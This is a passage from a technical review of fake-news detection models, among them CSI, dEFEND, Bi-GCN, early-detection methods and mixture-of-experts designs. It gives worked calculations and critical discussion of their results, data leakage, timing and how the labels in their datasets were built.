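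Suppose Capture's vector and the constant b_c together contribute −2 to each article's total, and the trained weight on pⱼ is 4. Article 1 then has a total of −2 + 4 × 0.6 = 0.4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.60 that it is fake. Article 2 has a total of 1.4 and a probability of 0.80. Two articles with identical streams of posts can therefore get quite different probabilities because of who shared them.

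However, averaging dilutes the scores of early promoters when many other users share a story. Ruchansky and colleagues motivate the module with small groups of accounts that heavily promote fake stories just after publication. If ten such accounts with scores of 0.9 launch a story and 990 ordinary users with scores of 0.1 then share it, the average is 0.108, close to the 0.1 of a story shared only by ordinary users. For popular stories, the early promoters can influence the verdict mainly through the user features in Capture's first few hours.

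All three modules train together on one loss, the cross-entropy with a penalty added:

Loss = −(1/N) Σⱼ [Lⱼ log L̂ⱼ + (1 − Lⱼ) log(1 − L̂ⱼ)] + (λ/2)‖W_u‖²

Lⱼ is the article's label, N is the number of training articles, and λ = 0.01. The penalty keeps the weights W_u small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual users. For the same reason, training switches off a random 20% of the units in Capture's two small layers at each step.

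The loss also shows what the user scores learn. Differentiating article j's term with respect to the score of one of its nⱼ sharers gives

w_p (L̂ⱼ − Lⱼ)/nⱼ,

where w_p is the weight on pⱼ. If w_p is positive, every fake article in the training set pushes the scores of everyone who shared it up, and every true article pushes them down. In the small case, if article 1 is fake, user C's score gets the same push as A's. A user's score is therefore a kind of smoothed record of the labels on the articles that the user, and others with similar sharing habits, engaged with.

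### Data and results

Ma, Gao and colleagues introduced the Twitter and Weibo collections in 2016 in *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each "article" in these collections is an event with all the posts about it. The events are news stories on Twitter and discussion topics on Weibo. The figures below come from Ruchansky and colleagues, except for the two rows of averages, which are calculated from their figures.

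| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 992 | 4,664 |
| Fake / true | 498 / 494 | 2,313 / 2,351 |
| Users | 233,719 | 2,819,338 |
| Engagements | 592,391 | 3,752,459 |
| Engagements per item | 597 | 805 |
| Engagements per user | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Average time span per item | 1,983 hours | 1,808 hours |

Copies of the Twitter data differ because Ma and colleagues published only the tweets' identifiers, so other researchers have to download the posts themselves. Chen and colleagues found that some posts were no longer available, but still collected 1,046,886 posts by 466,577 users, about twice as many of each as in CSI's copy. A model that depends on who shared what is more sensitive to such differences than one that uses only text, particularly if the missing accounts are ones that Twitter suspended.

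Ruchansky and colleagues ran their 80/5/15 split five times with different items held out, a procedure called five-fold cross-validation. The accuracies are:

| Model | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| DT-Rank (decision trees, enquiry phrases) | 0.624 | 0.732 |
| DTC (decision tree, hand-made features) | 0.711 | 0.831 |
| SVM-TS (support vector machine, features over time) | 0.767 | 0.857 |
| LSTM-1 | 0.814 | 0.896 |
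| GRU-2 | 0.835 | 0.910 |
| CI: text of posts only | 0.847 | 0.928 |
| CI-t: text and timing | 0.854 | 0.939 |
| CSI: text, timing and users | 0.892 | 0.953 |

The best earlier network is Ma and colleagues' own GRU-2. Like CSI, it groups posts into time intervals, but it represents their text by weighted word counts and processes them with two layers of GRUs. CSI makes about two-thirds as many mistakes as GRU-2 on Twitter and about half as many on Weibo. Since the classes are almost balanced, a program that always gives the same answer would have an accuracy of about 0.50.

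The size of CSI's lead over GRU-2, the earlier multi-layer GRU network, depends on how well GRU-2 performs. Chen and colleagues ran GRU-2 on their own copy of the Weibo data and got an F1 of 0.830, against 0.914 in CSI's comparison. That gap of 0.084 is about twice CSI's F1 lead of 0.040, though much of it may be because Chen and colleagues trained on only about half of the items. *Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (2020) gives 0.910 as the accuracy Ma and colleagues published for GRU-2 on Weibo, and lists three other models that reach 0.921, 0.933 and 0.943 on the same events. CSI's accuracy of 0.953 is still the highest, but only by one percentage point, and the splits may not match.

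### What each input adds

The last three rows of the table are an ablation, which compares versions of the model with parts removed. With only the text of the posts, the model reaches an accuracy of 0.847 on Twitter and 0.928 on Weibo, slightly better than GRU-2. Most of CSI's accuracy therefore comes from what people write when they share a story, and some of that text is the story's headline.

Adding the number of posts and the gaps between them raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on Twitter and 1.1 on Weibo. Each Twitter test set holds 15% of the items, or about 149 stories, so the gain there is about one story. Ruchansky and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between the five runs, and a difference this small could easily be noise. The Weibo test sets have about 700 items, so the gain there is about eight items per test set and deserves a little more confidence.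 The timing may add little because the text-only version also processes the hours in order and so already has some information about how a discussion develops.

Information about users adds 3.8 points on Twitter and 1.4 on Weibo. The gain on Twitter is much larger than the gain from timing, and it is the main evidence for the hybrid design. However, the last step of the ablation both puts the user features x_u into Capture and adds the whole Score module. Since Capture and Score take their user features from essentially the same matrix, one of these changes may account for nearly all of the gain. Testing each change alone would settle this, but Ruchansky and colleagues report neither test.

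The gain may be larger on Twitter because its users appear more often in the data, 2.5 times on average against 1.3, which gives the model more history to use. It may also come from how Ma and colleagues assembled the Twitter collection. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that they started with 778 stories that Snopes covered between March and December 2015, and took some true stories from two older datasets, published with papers from 2011 and 2013, to balance the classes. People who tweeted about an event in 2010 are unlikely to have shared many of the 2015 stories, so the co-sharing graph could separate old stories from new ones, and the old stories in this collection are all true. The network would then gain accuracy without learning anything about who spreads falsehoods. Rerunning the ablation on the 2015 stories alone would show how much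 of the 3.8-point gain remains.

Ruchansky and colleagues also sorted the vectors vⱼ that Capture produces for the test articles into five clusters. On Weibo, three of the clusters are nearly pure. One has 362 true and 5 fake items, another has 16 true and 326 fake, and the third has 72 fake and no true ones. The Twitter clusters are less pure, with about a third of the stories in two clusters where true and fake are almost evenly mixed. On both platforms, the fake items split into separate groups. The researchers suggest these may correspond to different kinds of fake news, such as satire and spam, but they did not check the clusters' contents to test this.

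### How small is the model?

CSI has about 52,000 weights and GRU-2 about 621,000, mainly because GRU-2 needs weights for every word in a large vocabulary, while CSI takes in a text vector of 100 numbers from doc2vec. A smaller network usually needs fewer labelled examples. Ruchansky and colleagues report that CSI performs about as well as GRU-2 with only 10% of the items for training, which on Twitter means about 99 stories.

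The figure of 52,000 doesn't include the user features. On Twitter, each user has 70 of these, 20 for Capture and 50 for Score, which makes about 16 million in total. On Weibo, the total is about 169 million. The SVD computes them before training, so gradient descent doesn't have to fit them. CSI needs relatively few training examples, but anyone running it has to store this large amount of user data and keep it up to date.

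### Do the scores pick out suspicious users?

Neither dataset has labels for users, so Ruchansky and colleagues could not directly check which accounts promoted fake news. As a proxy, they calculated ℓᵢ for each user, the fraction of the user's engagements that were with fake items, and compared it with the score sᵢ. The correlation was 0.525 on Twitter and 0.485 on Weibo. When they averaged both quantities over the users who engaged with each article, it rose to 0.671 and 0.646. Most users with the highest scores had an ℓᵢ close to 1.

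This check is weaker than it looks, because ℓᵢ comes from the same article labels that train the scores. As the derivative of the loss shows, training pushes a user's score towards the labels of the articles that the user shared. One would therefore expect a positive correlation if training worked at all, and Ruchansky and colleagues do not say that they restricted the comparison to articles outside the training set. The check does establish the direction of the scores. The formulas allow the weight on pⱼ to be negative, so a high score could have meant a trustworthy user.

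The problem is worse on Weibo. Since 2.82 million users produced only 3.75 million engagements, at least 1.89 million users, or two in three, must appear exactly once. For such a user, ℓᵢ equals the label of that one item, either 0 or 1. Someone who reposted a single false story, perhaps to ask whether it was true, has the same ℓᵢ of 1 as an account that posts only hoaxes.

Ruchansky and colleagues also compared the posting times of about 25 of the most suspicious users and about 25 of the least suspicious on each platform. The most suspicious were among the first to share fake items, while the two groups behaved alike on true ones. Suspicious users also tended to post about the same article several times in quick succession, and on Twitter they did so for both true and fake stories. This evidence depends less on the labels than the proxy does, but it covers about 50 users out of 233,719,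 chosen from the extremes.

A better test would compute users' scores from one set of articles and check whether they predict the proportion of fakes among the articles those users shared later. Another test could compare the scores with an outside list, such as accounts the platform has removed for coordinated activity.

Even an accurate score would reduce each user to a single number. Matwin, Milios and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis*, object that CSI assumes a user's suspiciousness is steady over time, whereas some people share fake news only occasionally. A user who believes false stories about vaccines may also be reliable on football, but CSI would apply the same score to both kinds of story.

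### Do the user matrices include the test articles?

CSI's user features come from a table of who shared which article. If the table includes the test articles, CSI has information about who shared each one, and how those users overlap with the sharers of the training articles, before it makes a prediction. This is a milder problem than training on the test labels, which stay hidden, but the task is different from judging a story that appears after the model is trained.

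Ruchansky and colleagues' paper contains some evidence, though not enough to be sure, that they included the held-out articles when building the user matrices. A caption describes the user graph as "constructed from the engagements over all articles in the data", and they mention no step that rebuilds the matrices for each of the five runs. The code may well answer the question. Bozarth and Budak (2020) assembled a public repository for it when they re-tested CSI on other data, and they link to it in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*. Recomputing the SVD from the training articles alone in each run and comparing the accuracies would show how much including the held-out articles matters.

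The formulas show what would happen to users who are new. If a person has shared none of the training articles, their row in the matrix is all zeros, and so is yᵢ. The score then reduces to

sᵢ = sigmoid(w_s · tanh(b_u) + b_s),

which is the same constant for every newcomer. On Weibo, users who appear only once account for at least half of all engagements. If the matrices came only from past articles, at least half of the posts about a typical Weibo item would therefore come from people about whom Score has nothing to say, and the average pⱼ would move towards the constant. The gain from user information on Weibo was only 1.4 points to begin with. Twitter users appear more often, so the loss there might be smaller, though the averages alone don't show how many Twitter users appear only once.

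Updating the scores is also laborious, because every new article changes the matrix. Matwin and colleagues count this among CSI's main drawbacks, since the module has to analyse every item each user has interacted with.

### How late does the verdict come?

Posts about an item span an average of 1,983 hours (83 days) on Twitter and 1,808 hours (75 days) on Weibo, and CSI's headline accuracies are based on all of these posts. Cao, Guo and colleagues point out that most rumour detectors of the time also assumed that data from a story's full lifetime would be available.

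By the end of the stream of posts that CSI processes, fact-checkers have usually finished. Chen and colleagues report that Snopes takes 54 hours on average to report on a rumour, and Weibo's own rumour-reporting centre takes 72. CSI's stream is about 37 times as long as the Snopes average on Twitter and 25 times as long as the centre's average on Weibo. Posts from later weeks can link to the Snopes article or explicitly call the story a hoax, and doc2vec will pick up those words. Chen and colleagues' model, which also uses the text of posts, gave more weight to words that expressed doubt, questions and anger than to words about the event.

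Some of CSI's accuracy may therefore come from readers who already knew whether the article was true. The ablation is consistent with this, since the text of the posts contributes most of the accuracy, but it does not prove it. A direct test would train and test only on posts made before the first published fact-check of each article. Ruchansky and colleagues varied the number of training items but not the number of hours of posts, so their results don't show how accurate CSI is on the first day, when a platform could still limit the spread. Later models such as FNED concentrated on that early period.

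## What did later models add to these designs?

Ruchansky and colleagues called CSI a hybrid model because it combines different kinds of evidence. Many later papers use the word for a network that stacks different kinds of layer and usually processes text alone. The difference matters when comparing scores, because data on readers' behaviour gives a detector information that the article doesn't contain, whereas an extra layer only changes how the detector processes the same words.

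### Stacking layers

One common design puts a convolutional layer before a recurrent one. The convolutional layer slides a small set of weights along the text and computes a number for every run of, say, three words, so it can detect an informative phrase wherever it occurs. The recurrent layer then processes these numbers in order. Newer designs start from BERT, a pretrained transformer whose word vectors, unlike GloVe's, depend on context.

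Alkudah (2025), in *Fake news detection in Arabic media*, put a bidirectional LSTM on top of AraBERT, a version of BERT for Arabic. The data were 606,912 articles from 134 news sites, with each article labeled by whether its site is credible, not credible or undecided. Alkudah randomly divided the articles into four parts and tested on each part after training on the other three, so articles from the same sites appear in both the training and test data.

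| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 89.3% |
| LSTM | 94.0% |
| Feedforward network on word counts | 95.0% |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 95.8% |
| AraBERT | 97.0% |
| AraBERT with LSTM | 97.5% |

The LSTM layer adds half a point. Over the four runs, the stacked model beat plain AraBERT twice, tied once and lost once, so the gain could easily be noise. It is also unclear how the LSTM could help, because by Alkudah's description it receives a single vector summarizing the article, which gives it no order to learn from. Naive Bayes, which ignores word order, comes within two points of the best model. As with 3HAN, this may be because the sites are easy to tell apart.

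### dEFEND: pairing sentences with comments

dEFEND is a hybrid in CSI's sense. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, combined the full text of an article with the comments that Twitter users made about it. They wanted the network to pick out the sentences worth checking and the comments that explain what is wrong with them.

The article goes through word GRUs, word attention and sentence GRUs, as in a HAN, which gives one vector per sentence. Comments are short, so they have no sentence level and go through only their own word GRUs and word attention, which gives one vector per comment.

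The new part is co-attention, in which the comments help to weight the sentences and the sentences help to weight the comments. Put the N sentence vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and the T comment vectors as the columns of C. The network first computes

F = tanh(Cᵀ W S),

a table with one row per comment and one column per sentence. Each entry lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely a comment and a sentence are related, according to the trained weights W. The sentence weights then follow from

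Hₛ = tanh(Wₛ S + (W_c C) F)

aₛ = softmax(wₛ · Hₛ),

where softmax turns scores into weights, as in 3HAN's attention. The term (W_c C)F adds to each sentence the comments related to it, in proportion to their entries in F. The comment weights come from the same formula with the roles of S and C exchanged and F transposed.

Shu and colleagues give the example of a false story that the Obama administration granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. One sentence makes this claim, another merely calls the news a bombshell, and a commenter objects that a president can't grant citizenship. If each vector is reduced to one number for illustration, both sentences might have a value of 0.2 after Wₛ and the objection a value of 1 after W_c. The objection's entry in F might be 0.9 for the claim and 0.1 for the bombshell sentence. The claim then gets tanh(0.2 + 0.9) = 0.80 and the other sentence gets tanh(0.2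 + 0.1) = 0.29. If wₛ is 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Without the comment, both weights would be 0.5.

Finally, dEFEND joins the weighted sum of the sentences to the weighted sum of the comments and passes the result through one layer that returns the probabilities that the news is real and that it is fake.

Shu and colleagues tested it on FakeNewsNet, which has 415 political stories checked by PolitiFact and 5,816 celebrity stories from the fact-checking site GossipCop. They kept only stories with at least three comments, trained on a random 75%, tested on the rest, and averaged five runs. The table below gives the 2019 accuracies, with the first row calculated from the class sizes.

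| Model | Evidence | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | none | 0.651 | 0.617 |
| HAN | article | 0.837 | 0.742 |
| HPA-BLSTM | comments | 0.846 | 0.753 |
| CSI without user features | article and comments | 0.827 | 0.772 |
| dEFEND | article and comments | 0.904 | 0.808 |

A PolitiFact test set has only about 104 stories, so dEFEND's lead over CSI there is about eight stories. Its lead on GossipCop is smaller in percentage points but amounts to about 50 stories. Shu and colleagues left out CSI's user features to make the comparison fair, so the table doesn't show how dEFEND compares with the full CSI. Articles and comments seem to complement each other. When Shu and colleagues used only the comments, F1 fell by 4.2% on PolitiFact and by 18.2% on GossipCop.

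They also tested the explanations on people, which Singhania and colleagues had not done for 3HAN. Paid workers compared the five top-weighted comments from dEFEND with the five from HPA-BLSTM for 50 fake stories, and 98 of 150 judgements favoured dEFEND, a real but modest preference. In the Iranian story, the objection about presidential powers ranked first, with a weight of 0.0160. But the meaningless fragment "Walkaway from their" got 0.0080, almost as much as a relevant comment about bribery (0.0086).

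The test of the sentences was weaker. Shu and colleagues compared dEFEND's top sentences with those chosen by ClaimBuster, which scores whether a sentence contains a checkable factual claim. The two agreed well, but a checkable claim may be true, so the test doesn't show that dEFEND finds the false sentences. The comments are more useful to fact-checkers, because a good one gives a reason they can verify.

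### How a story spreads

dEFEND needs a long article with comments, and many posts have neither. *GCAN* (2020) presents a network for this case. It uses a short source tweet and the users who retweeted it, without any comment text, and applies co-attention between the tweet and the retweets. Other designers went further and made the pattern of sharing itself the input.

This pattern is a tree, or a group of trees. *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (2020) calls a tweet that links directly to a news item a root tweet. Each root tweet and its retweets form a cascade, and all the cascades together make up the item's propagation pattern. A graph neural network takes in such a structure by giving every post a vector and then letting linked posts exchange information, a procedure called message passing. In the common version that Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020),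 in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, started from, one round computes

hᵢ′ = ReLU( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) ).

The sum covers post i and every post linked to it, and dᵢ is the number of those links plus one. W holds trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The division stops a post with thousands of replies from getting very large values.

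Suppose a source post has two replies, and each post has one feature that is 1 if the post expresses doubt and 0 otherwise. Both replies express doubt and the source doesn't. With W = 1, one round changes the source post's value from 0 to 1/√6 + 1/√6 = 0.82 and each reply's value from 1 to 0.50. The source post's value now reflects the doubt in its replies. A second round brings in information from posts two steps away.

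Messages in this version flow both ways along every link, so the network can't distinguish a post from the replies to it. Bian and colleagues' model, Bi-GCN, runs two networks in parallel, one passing information only down the tree, from a post to its replies, and the other only up. Each does two rounds of message passing, and after each round the model attaches the source post's earlier vector to every post. It then averages the posts in each network, joins the two averages and predicts a label.

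Bi-GCN reached an accuracy of 0.961 with random five-fold splits on the 4,664 Weibo events that CSI used. CSI had reached 0.953, though with different splits. On two smaller Twitter collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, Bi-GCN reached 0.886 and 0.880 with four labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour). It is hard to say how much of this accuracy comes from the shape of the tree, because the network also uses the word counts of each post. Attaching the source post improved every version Bian and colleagues tried, but using only one direction did not always beat ignoring direction.

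Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, give better evidence on spreading because they removed groups of features one at a time. They collected 1,129 links to stories that fact-checkers had judged individually, along with 158,951 Twitter cascades. Their graph links two tweets if one author follows the other or if the story passed between them. The story's route is partly a guess. They assumed that a retweeter had seen the story from the most recent earlier poster whom the retweeter follows or, if there was none, from the poster with the most followers. The network also learns how much weight to give each neighbour, instead of using the fixed weights in the formula above.

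Monti and colleagues' model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.927 on a set of stories of which about 17% were fake. It scored nearly 0.90 using only features of user profiles, the social network and how the stories spread. For single cascades, removing the words of the tweets raised the score by 4%. Monti and colleagues explain that 15 stories account for a fifth of all cascades, so the model could memorise their wording. The result supports CSI's premise that who shares a story, and how, provides information that the text does not. However, the profile features include the user's self-description and the date the account was created, which may be enough to recognise individual accounts that share many stories.

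### Waiting time against accuracy

Every model that uses readers' responses has to wait for them. Monti and colleagues measured how the wait affected performance by cutting off the data after each hour and retraining the model. The ROC-AUC passed 0.90 after about two hours and levelled off after about 15. By then, 86% of the first day's tweets about a typical story had been posted.

Liu and Wu (2018), in *Early Detection of Fake News on Social Media Through Propagation Path Classification*, tried to cut detection time to minutes. They noticed that most early sharers retweet a story without comment and directly from the source, so at first there is little text or retweet structure to analyse. The platform does know who shared the story, so they described each sharer by eight profile features, such as the number of followers, the age of the account, the length of the username and whether the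 account is verified.

The method represents each story as a sequence of its sharers in order of time, cutting long sequences to a fixed length and repeating some sharers in short ones. A GRU processes the whole sequence, while a convolutional layer processes every three consecutive sharers. The model averages each set of outputs and joins the two results. Its architecture is a layer-stacking hybrid, but it uses only one kind of evidence and no text.

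Liu and Wu found that accuracy stopped rising once the sequence reached about 40 retweets on Twitter or 30 on Weibo, which took about five minutes. Their later model, described in *FNED* (Liu and Wu, 2020), uses what sharers write as well as their profiles. It also learns from many unlabelled stories, and needs labels for only 10% of the fake ones.

| Model | Evidence | Wait | Score in the original paper |
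|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wu, 2018 | profiles of the first 30–40 sharers | about 5 minutes | accuracy 85% (Twitter), 92% (Weibo) |
| FNED, 2020 | profiles and comments, under 50 retweets | 5 minutes | accuracy above 90% |
| Monti and colleagues, 2019 | tweets, profiles, follower links | about 2 hours | ROC-AUC above 0.90 |
| CSI, 2017 | all posts | 75–83 days on average | accuracy 89% (Twitter), 95% (Weibo) |

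The rows come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that the models reach most of their accuracy early. The five-minute figures are less impressive because the stories in these collections are unusually popular. Bian and colleagues report that every story in Twitter15 has at least 55 posts and every story in Twitter16 has at least 81. In Monti and colleagues' data, the average cascade has 2.79 tweets, so most cascades will never reach 40 retweets, let alone in five minutes.

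The Twitter15, Twitter16 and Weibo collections did not include user profiles, so Liu and Wu downloaded them for their study. A downloaded profile shows the account as it is on that day, including followers gained since the story spread, and accounts that no longer exist have no profile to download. A platform running the model live would have somewhat different numbers. Relying on downloaded profiles may also make the results hard to reproduce. When Bian and colleagues ran the 2018 model, they got 0.916 on Weibo, close to the published 0.921. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, they got 0.477 and 0.564, compared with the published 0.842 and 0.863. If the published figures are right, Bi-GCN's lead over this model on the two Twitter collections is only 4.4 and 1.7 points.

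### Before anyone has shared the article

When an article is published, Liu and Wu's method and CSI have no input, and dEFEND has the article but not the comments it uses to weight the sentences. After the first tweet, Liu and Wu's method fills its whole sequence with copies of one user's profile. Bi-GCN's tree has only one post, so no messages can pass between posts.

That leaves the article itself, the publisher's record and outside facts. A platform could use a text model for the first verdict and update it as people share the story, but the first verdict would matter most for limiting the spread.

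### Sub-models for different topics

Training one text model on several topics is also difficult because the same words mean different things in each. "Secret" and "miracle" may be warning signs in a health story but harmless in a football report. A single model for all topics has to average over these differences, while a separate model for each topic has few training examples. MERMAID and MDFEND, a 2021 detector for Chinese social media posts, use a mixture of experts as a compromise.

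The experts are several small networks that all process the same article, and each produces its own vector rᵢ. A gate, which is another small network, decides how much each expert counts. In MDFEND, the gate takes in a vector for the article's topic and a vector for its text, and turns them into weights:

g = softmax(G(topic, text))

v = Σᵢ gᵢ rᵢ

A final layer predicts the label from v. If the gate gives three experts scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 for a health story, their weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. For a football report, the gate might give the third expert the highest weight instead.

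The experts specialise through training, without being assigned topics, because the error signal that reaches expert i is multiplied by gᵢ. In the example, the first expert gets 63% of the signal and the third 14%, so health stories mainly change the first expert, which makes it more useful for later health stories. Topics with similar patterns can still share an expert, which helps small topics. The design is weak on topics that were absent from training, because their topic vectors are untrained and the gate has no good basis for choosing among the experts.

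Some models use experts for things other than topics. MIMoE-FND, for example, uses them to model whether a post's text and image agree.

### What recent detectors compare themselves with

HAN and dEFEND are still standard baselines. Wang, Gao and colleagues compared both with their own detector, DelSA, in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (October 2026). DelSA uses a language model to list the events in an article, looks for evidence about them in Wikipedia, and checks whether they happened in the order the article implies. All accuracies below come from that paper's own runs.

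| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.724 | 0.734 |
| dEFEND | 0.821 | 0.849 |
| BERT | 0.850 | 0.828 |
| DRES | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| DelSA | 0.932 | 0.869 |

dEFEND's 0.904 on PolitiFact has become 0.821, but the data are different too. Wang and colleagues used 741 PolitiFact stories, against the 415 with at least three comments in the 2019 test, so some of the added stories may have few comments or none. DRES uses text alone and picks a suitable text representation and set of classifiers for each article. It beats dEFEND on both collections, so comments are clearly not necessary for a high score on them.

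Of the 12 detectors in this comparison, Wang and colleagues describe only dEFEND as using readers' comments. None of the 12 uses the repost tree. Privacy may be part of the reason. Yin and colleagues cite it as a reason for leaving user profiles out of Ember.

Wang and colleagues also built ChronoFake, a collection of 30,706 generated articles in which every event is real but the false articles put the events in the wrong order. About 68% of the articles are true. HAN got an accuracy of 0.672 and dEFEND 0.681. These scores, along with their precision and F1, are almost exactly what a program would get by calling every article true. HAN could learn nothing from the wording of the false articles, and dEFEND presumably had no comments to use, since the articles never circulated.

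DelSA keeps part of the 2016 HAN design. It encodes each event and its evidence with BERT. Then, like the upper level of a HAN, it runs a bidirectional LSTM over the resulting vectors and combines them with learned attention weights.

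## Where do the datasets and their labels come from?

Supervised training needs thousands of labelled items, and the people who build detectors rarely judge the news themselves. They usually take their labels from existing sources, such as a fact-checker's rating of one claim, a rating of a whole website, or the theme of the online forum where a post appeared.

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built the LIAR dataset from short statements, mostly by Republicans and Democrats, that PolitiFact's editors had rated on a six-step scale. For FakeNewsNet, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) took verdicts from PolitiFact and GossipCop, then searched for the articles behind them and the tweets that shared those articles. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, collected the articles in 194 outlets' news feeds and attached ratings to the outlets. The ISOT research lab at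 the University of Victoria combined articles from legitimate sites with articles from sites that PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019), in *r/Fakeddit*, collected Reddit posts and gave each one the label of its subreddit, the themed forum it came from.

| Dataset | Size | Period | Unit | Who or what decided the label | Social data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 (23,481 fake) | mainly 2016 | article | the publisher | none |
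| LIAR | 12,836 | mostly 2007–2016 | claim | PolitiFact editors, one by one | none, but details of the speaker |
| FakeNewsNet: PolitiFact | 1,056 (432 fake) | up to about 2018 | article | PolitiFact's verdicts | 564,129 tweets, with replies, retweets and profiles |
| FakeNewsNet: GossipCop | 22,140 (5,323 fake) | up to about 2018 | article | GossipCop's scores for fakes, the publisher for real items | 1,396,548 tweets, with the same additions |
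| NELA-GT-2018 | 713,534 from 194 outlets | Feb–Nov 2018 | article | eight assessors of outlets | none |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 1.12 million from 260 outlets | 2019 | article | assessors of outlets | none |
| NELA-GT-2020 | nearly 1.8 million from 519 outlets | 2020 | article | Media Bias/Fact Check, by outlet | only tweets quoted in articles |
| NELA-GT-2022 | 1,778,361 from 361 outlets | 2022 | article | Media Bias/Fact Check, by outlet | only tweets quoted in articles |
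| Fakeddit | 1,063,106 | Mar 2008–Oct 2019 | post | theme of the subreddit | comments and votes |
| Twitter rumours | 992 (498 fake) | mostly 2015, some true events older | event | Snopes, plus older datasets for some true events | 592,391 engagements |
| Weibo rumours | 4,664 (2,313 fake) | up to 2016 | event | Weibo's rumour-reporting centre | 3,752,459 engagements |

Most of these figures come from the papers that introduced the datasets. For the later NELA-GT editions, these are *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) and two papers by Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) and *NELA-GT-2022* (2022). The ISOT counts come from *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026), and the period ISOT covers comes from a survey, *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). Ma and colleagues assembled the two rumour sets, and the sizes given are those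 of the copies used for CSI.

Second-hand descriptions of these datasets are sometimes wrong. Nakamura et al. and Zhou et al. both put FakeNewsNet at about 603,000 items, but its creators count 23,196 articles. Kishi et al. list ISOT among the datasets with article-level labels, but nobody checked its articles one by one. Its fake articles come from unreliable sites. Its real articles all come from Reuters, according to both Kishi et al. and the documentation of a cleaned copy, *corpus isot fake news*, so the "real" label means that Reuters published the article. In Kishi et al.'s test, BERT reached an F1 of 0.999 on ISOT.

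### A few checked claims or a million unchecked articles

LIAR's labels are the most careful in the table. An editor trained in journalism investigated each statement and wrote a report citing the evidence. Wang reread a random sample of the reports to check whether they justified the ratings, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But this process produced fewer than 13,000 labels in about a decade, while the NELA-GT team collected 1.78 million articles in 2022 alone.

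Fact-checkers also tend to check stories that are already getting attention. Nørregaard and colleagues point out that a hyperpartisan outlet can publish thousands of articles a year that no fact-checker sees. Datasets built from social media have a similar gap. The Drudge Report was the 41st most visited site in the United States at the time of their paper, but it got only 4% of its visits through links on social media. Propaganda can also mislead through selection and emphasis, without making any false claim that a fact-checker could rate.

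Fact-checkers usually judge a claim, so someone has to find the article that made it, and a correct verdict can end up on the wrong article. In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) collected the links on Snopes's fact-checking pages and examined 312 of the linked articles by hand. Only 145 of them spread the claim that Snopes had rated. Another 125 gave background, 38 were irrelevant, and the rest were ambiguous or argued against the claim. A program that copied Snopes's verdict to every linked article would have mislabelled or misused more than half of them. The task is hard for people too, as the two annotators disagreed on 146 of the 312 items and a third person had to decide.

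Shu and colleagues had a harder version of this problem with GossipCop, which didn't always link to the story it was debunking. GossipCop's headlines state the correction, for example that Jennifer Aniston is *not* wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring. So the researchers removed the negative words, searched Google for what was left, and took the best match. If the original story has disappeared, this search can return a different article about the same people, which then gets the label "fake". The article about the New York truck attack probably got its label this way.

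Site-level labels avoid the search and take almost no work per article. They are also available as soon as a rated outlet publishes something, which helps because fact-checked collections go out of date quickly. However, everything an outlet publishes gets the same label. The Daily Mail's accurate report on Roy Moore's lawsuit, for example, counts as unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site "low" for factual reporting.

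Such cases add noise and also push a model to learn which outlet published a story. Suppose five reliable outlets and three unreliable ones run nearly the same story. A model that judges only the content should give all eight versions the same probability of being fake, and a probability of 3/8 minimises the cross-entropy loss. The average loss is then 0.66, barely below the 0.69 it would get by predicting 1/2 for every version. The model can lower the loss further only by identifying each version's outlet from cues such as house style, standard phrases or caption layout, so gradient descent will push it towards using them.

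A collection that BuzzFeed News published in 2016 gives a rough idea of how many articles from a disreputable site are false. Its journalists checked articles that three right-wing, three left-wing and three mainstream Facebook pages posted during the US election campaign. Torabi Asr and Taboada recovered the text of 1,380 of these articles. The journalists had rated 1,090 of them (79%) mostly true, 170 a mixture of true and false, and 64 mostly false, and had found no factual content in the other 56. Six of the nine pages were partisan, so labelling everything from a partisan page fake would have mislabelled many articles. A site-level label is more defensible for sites that invent stories, since they presumably publish a larger share of false articles.

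### Where the true examples come from

Fact-checkers mainly write about stories that look false. Almost 90% of the stories on GossipCop, for example, scored below 5 on its scale from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Datasets also need true stories, which their builders usually have to get elsewhere. Any difference between the two sources becomes a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with truth.

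Shu and colleagues took all of GossipCop's real articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site, and counted everything on the site as real. These 16,817 articles make up 96% of the real articles in FakeNewsNet. Nearly three-quarters of all items in FakeNewsNet are therefore labelled only by who published them, although the dataset is known for article-level labels.

Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, using only the titles in this collection. It classified about 78% of the items correctly, while BERT, using the title and the full text, got 81%. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". The top words for "reliable" were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards".

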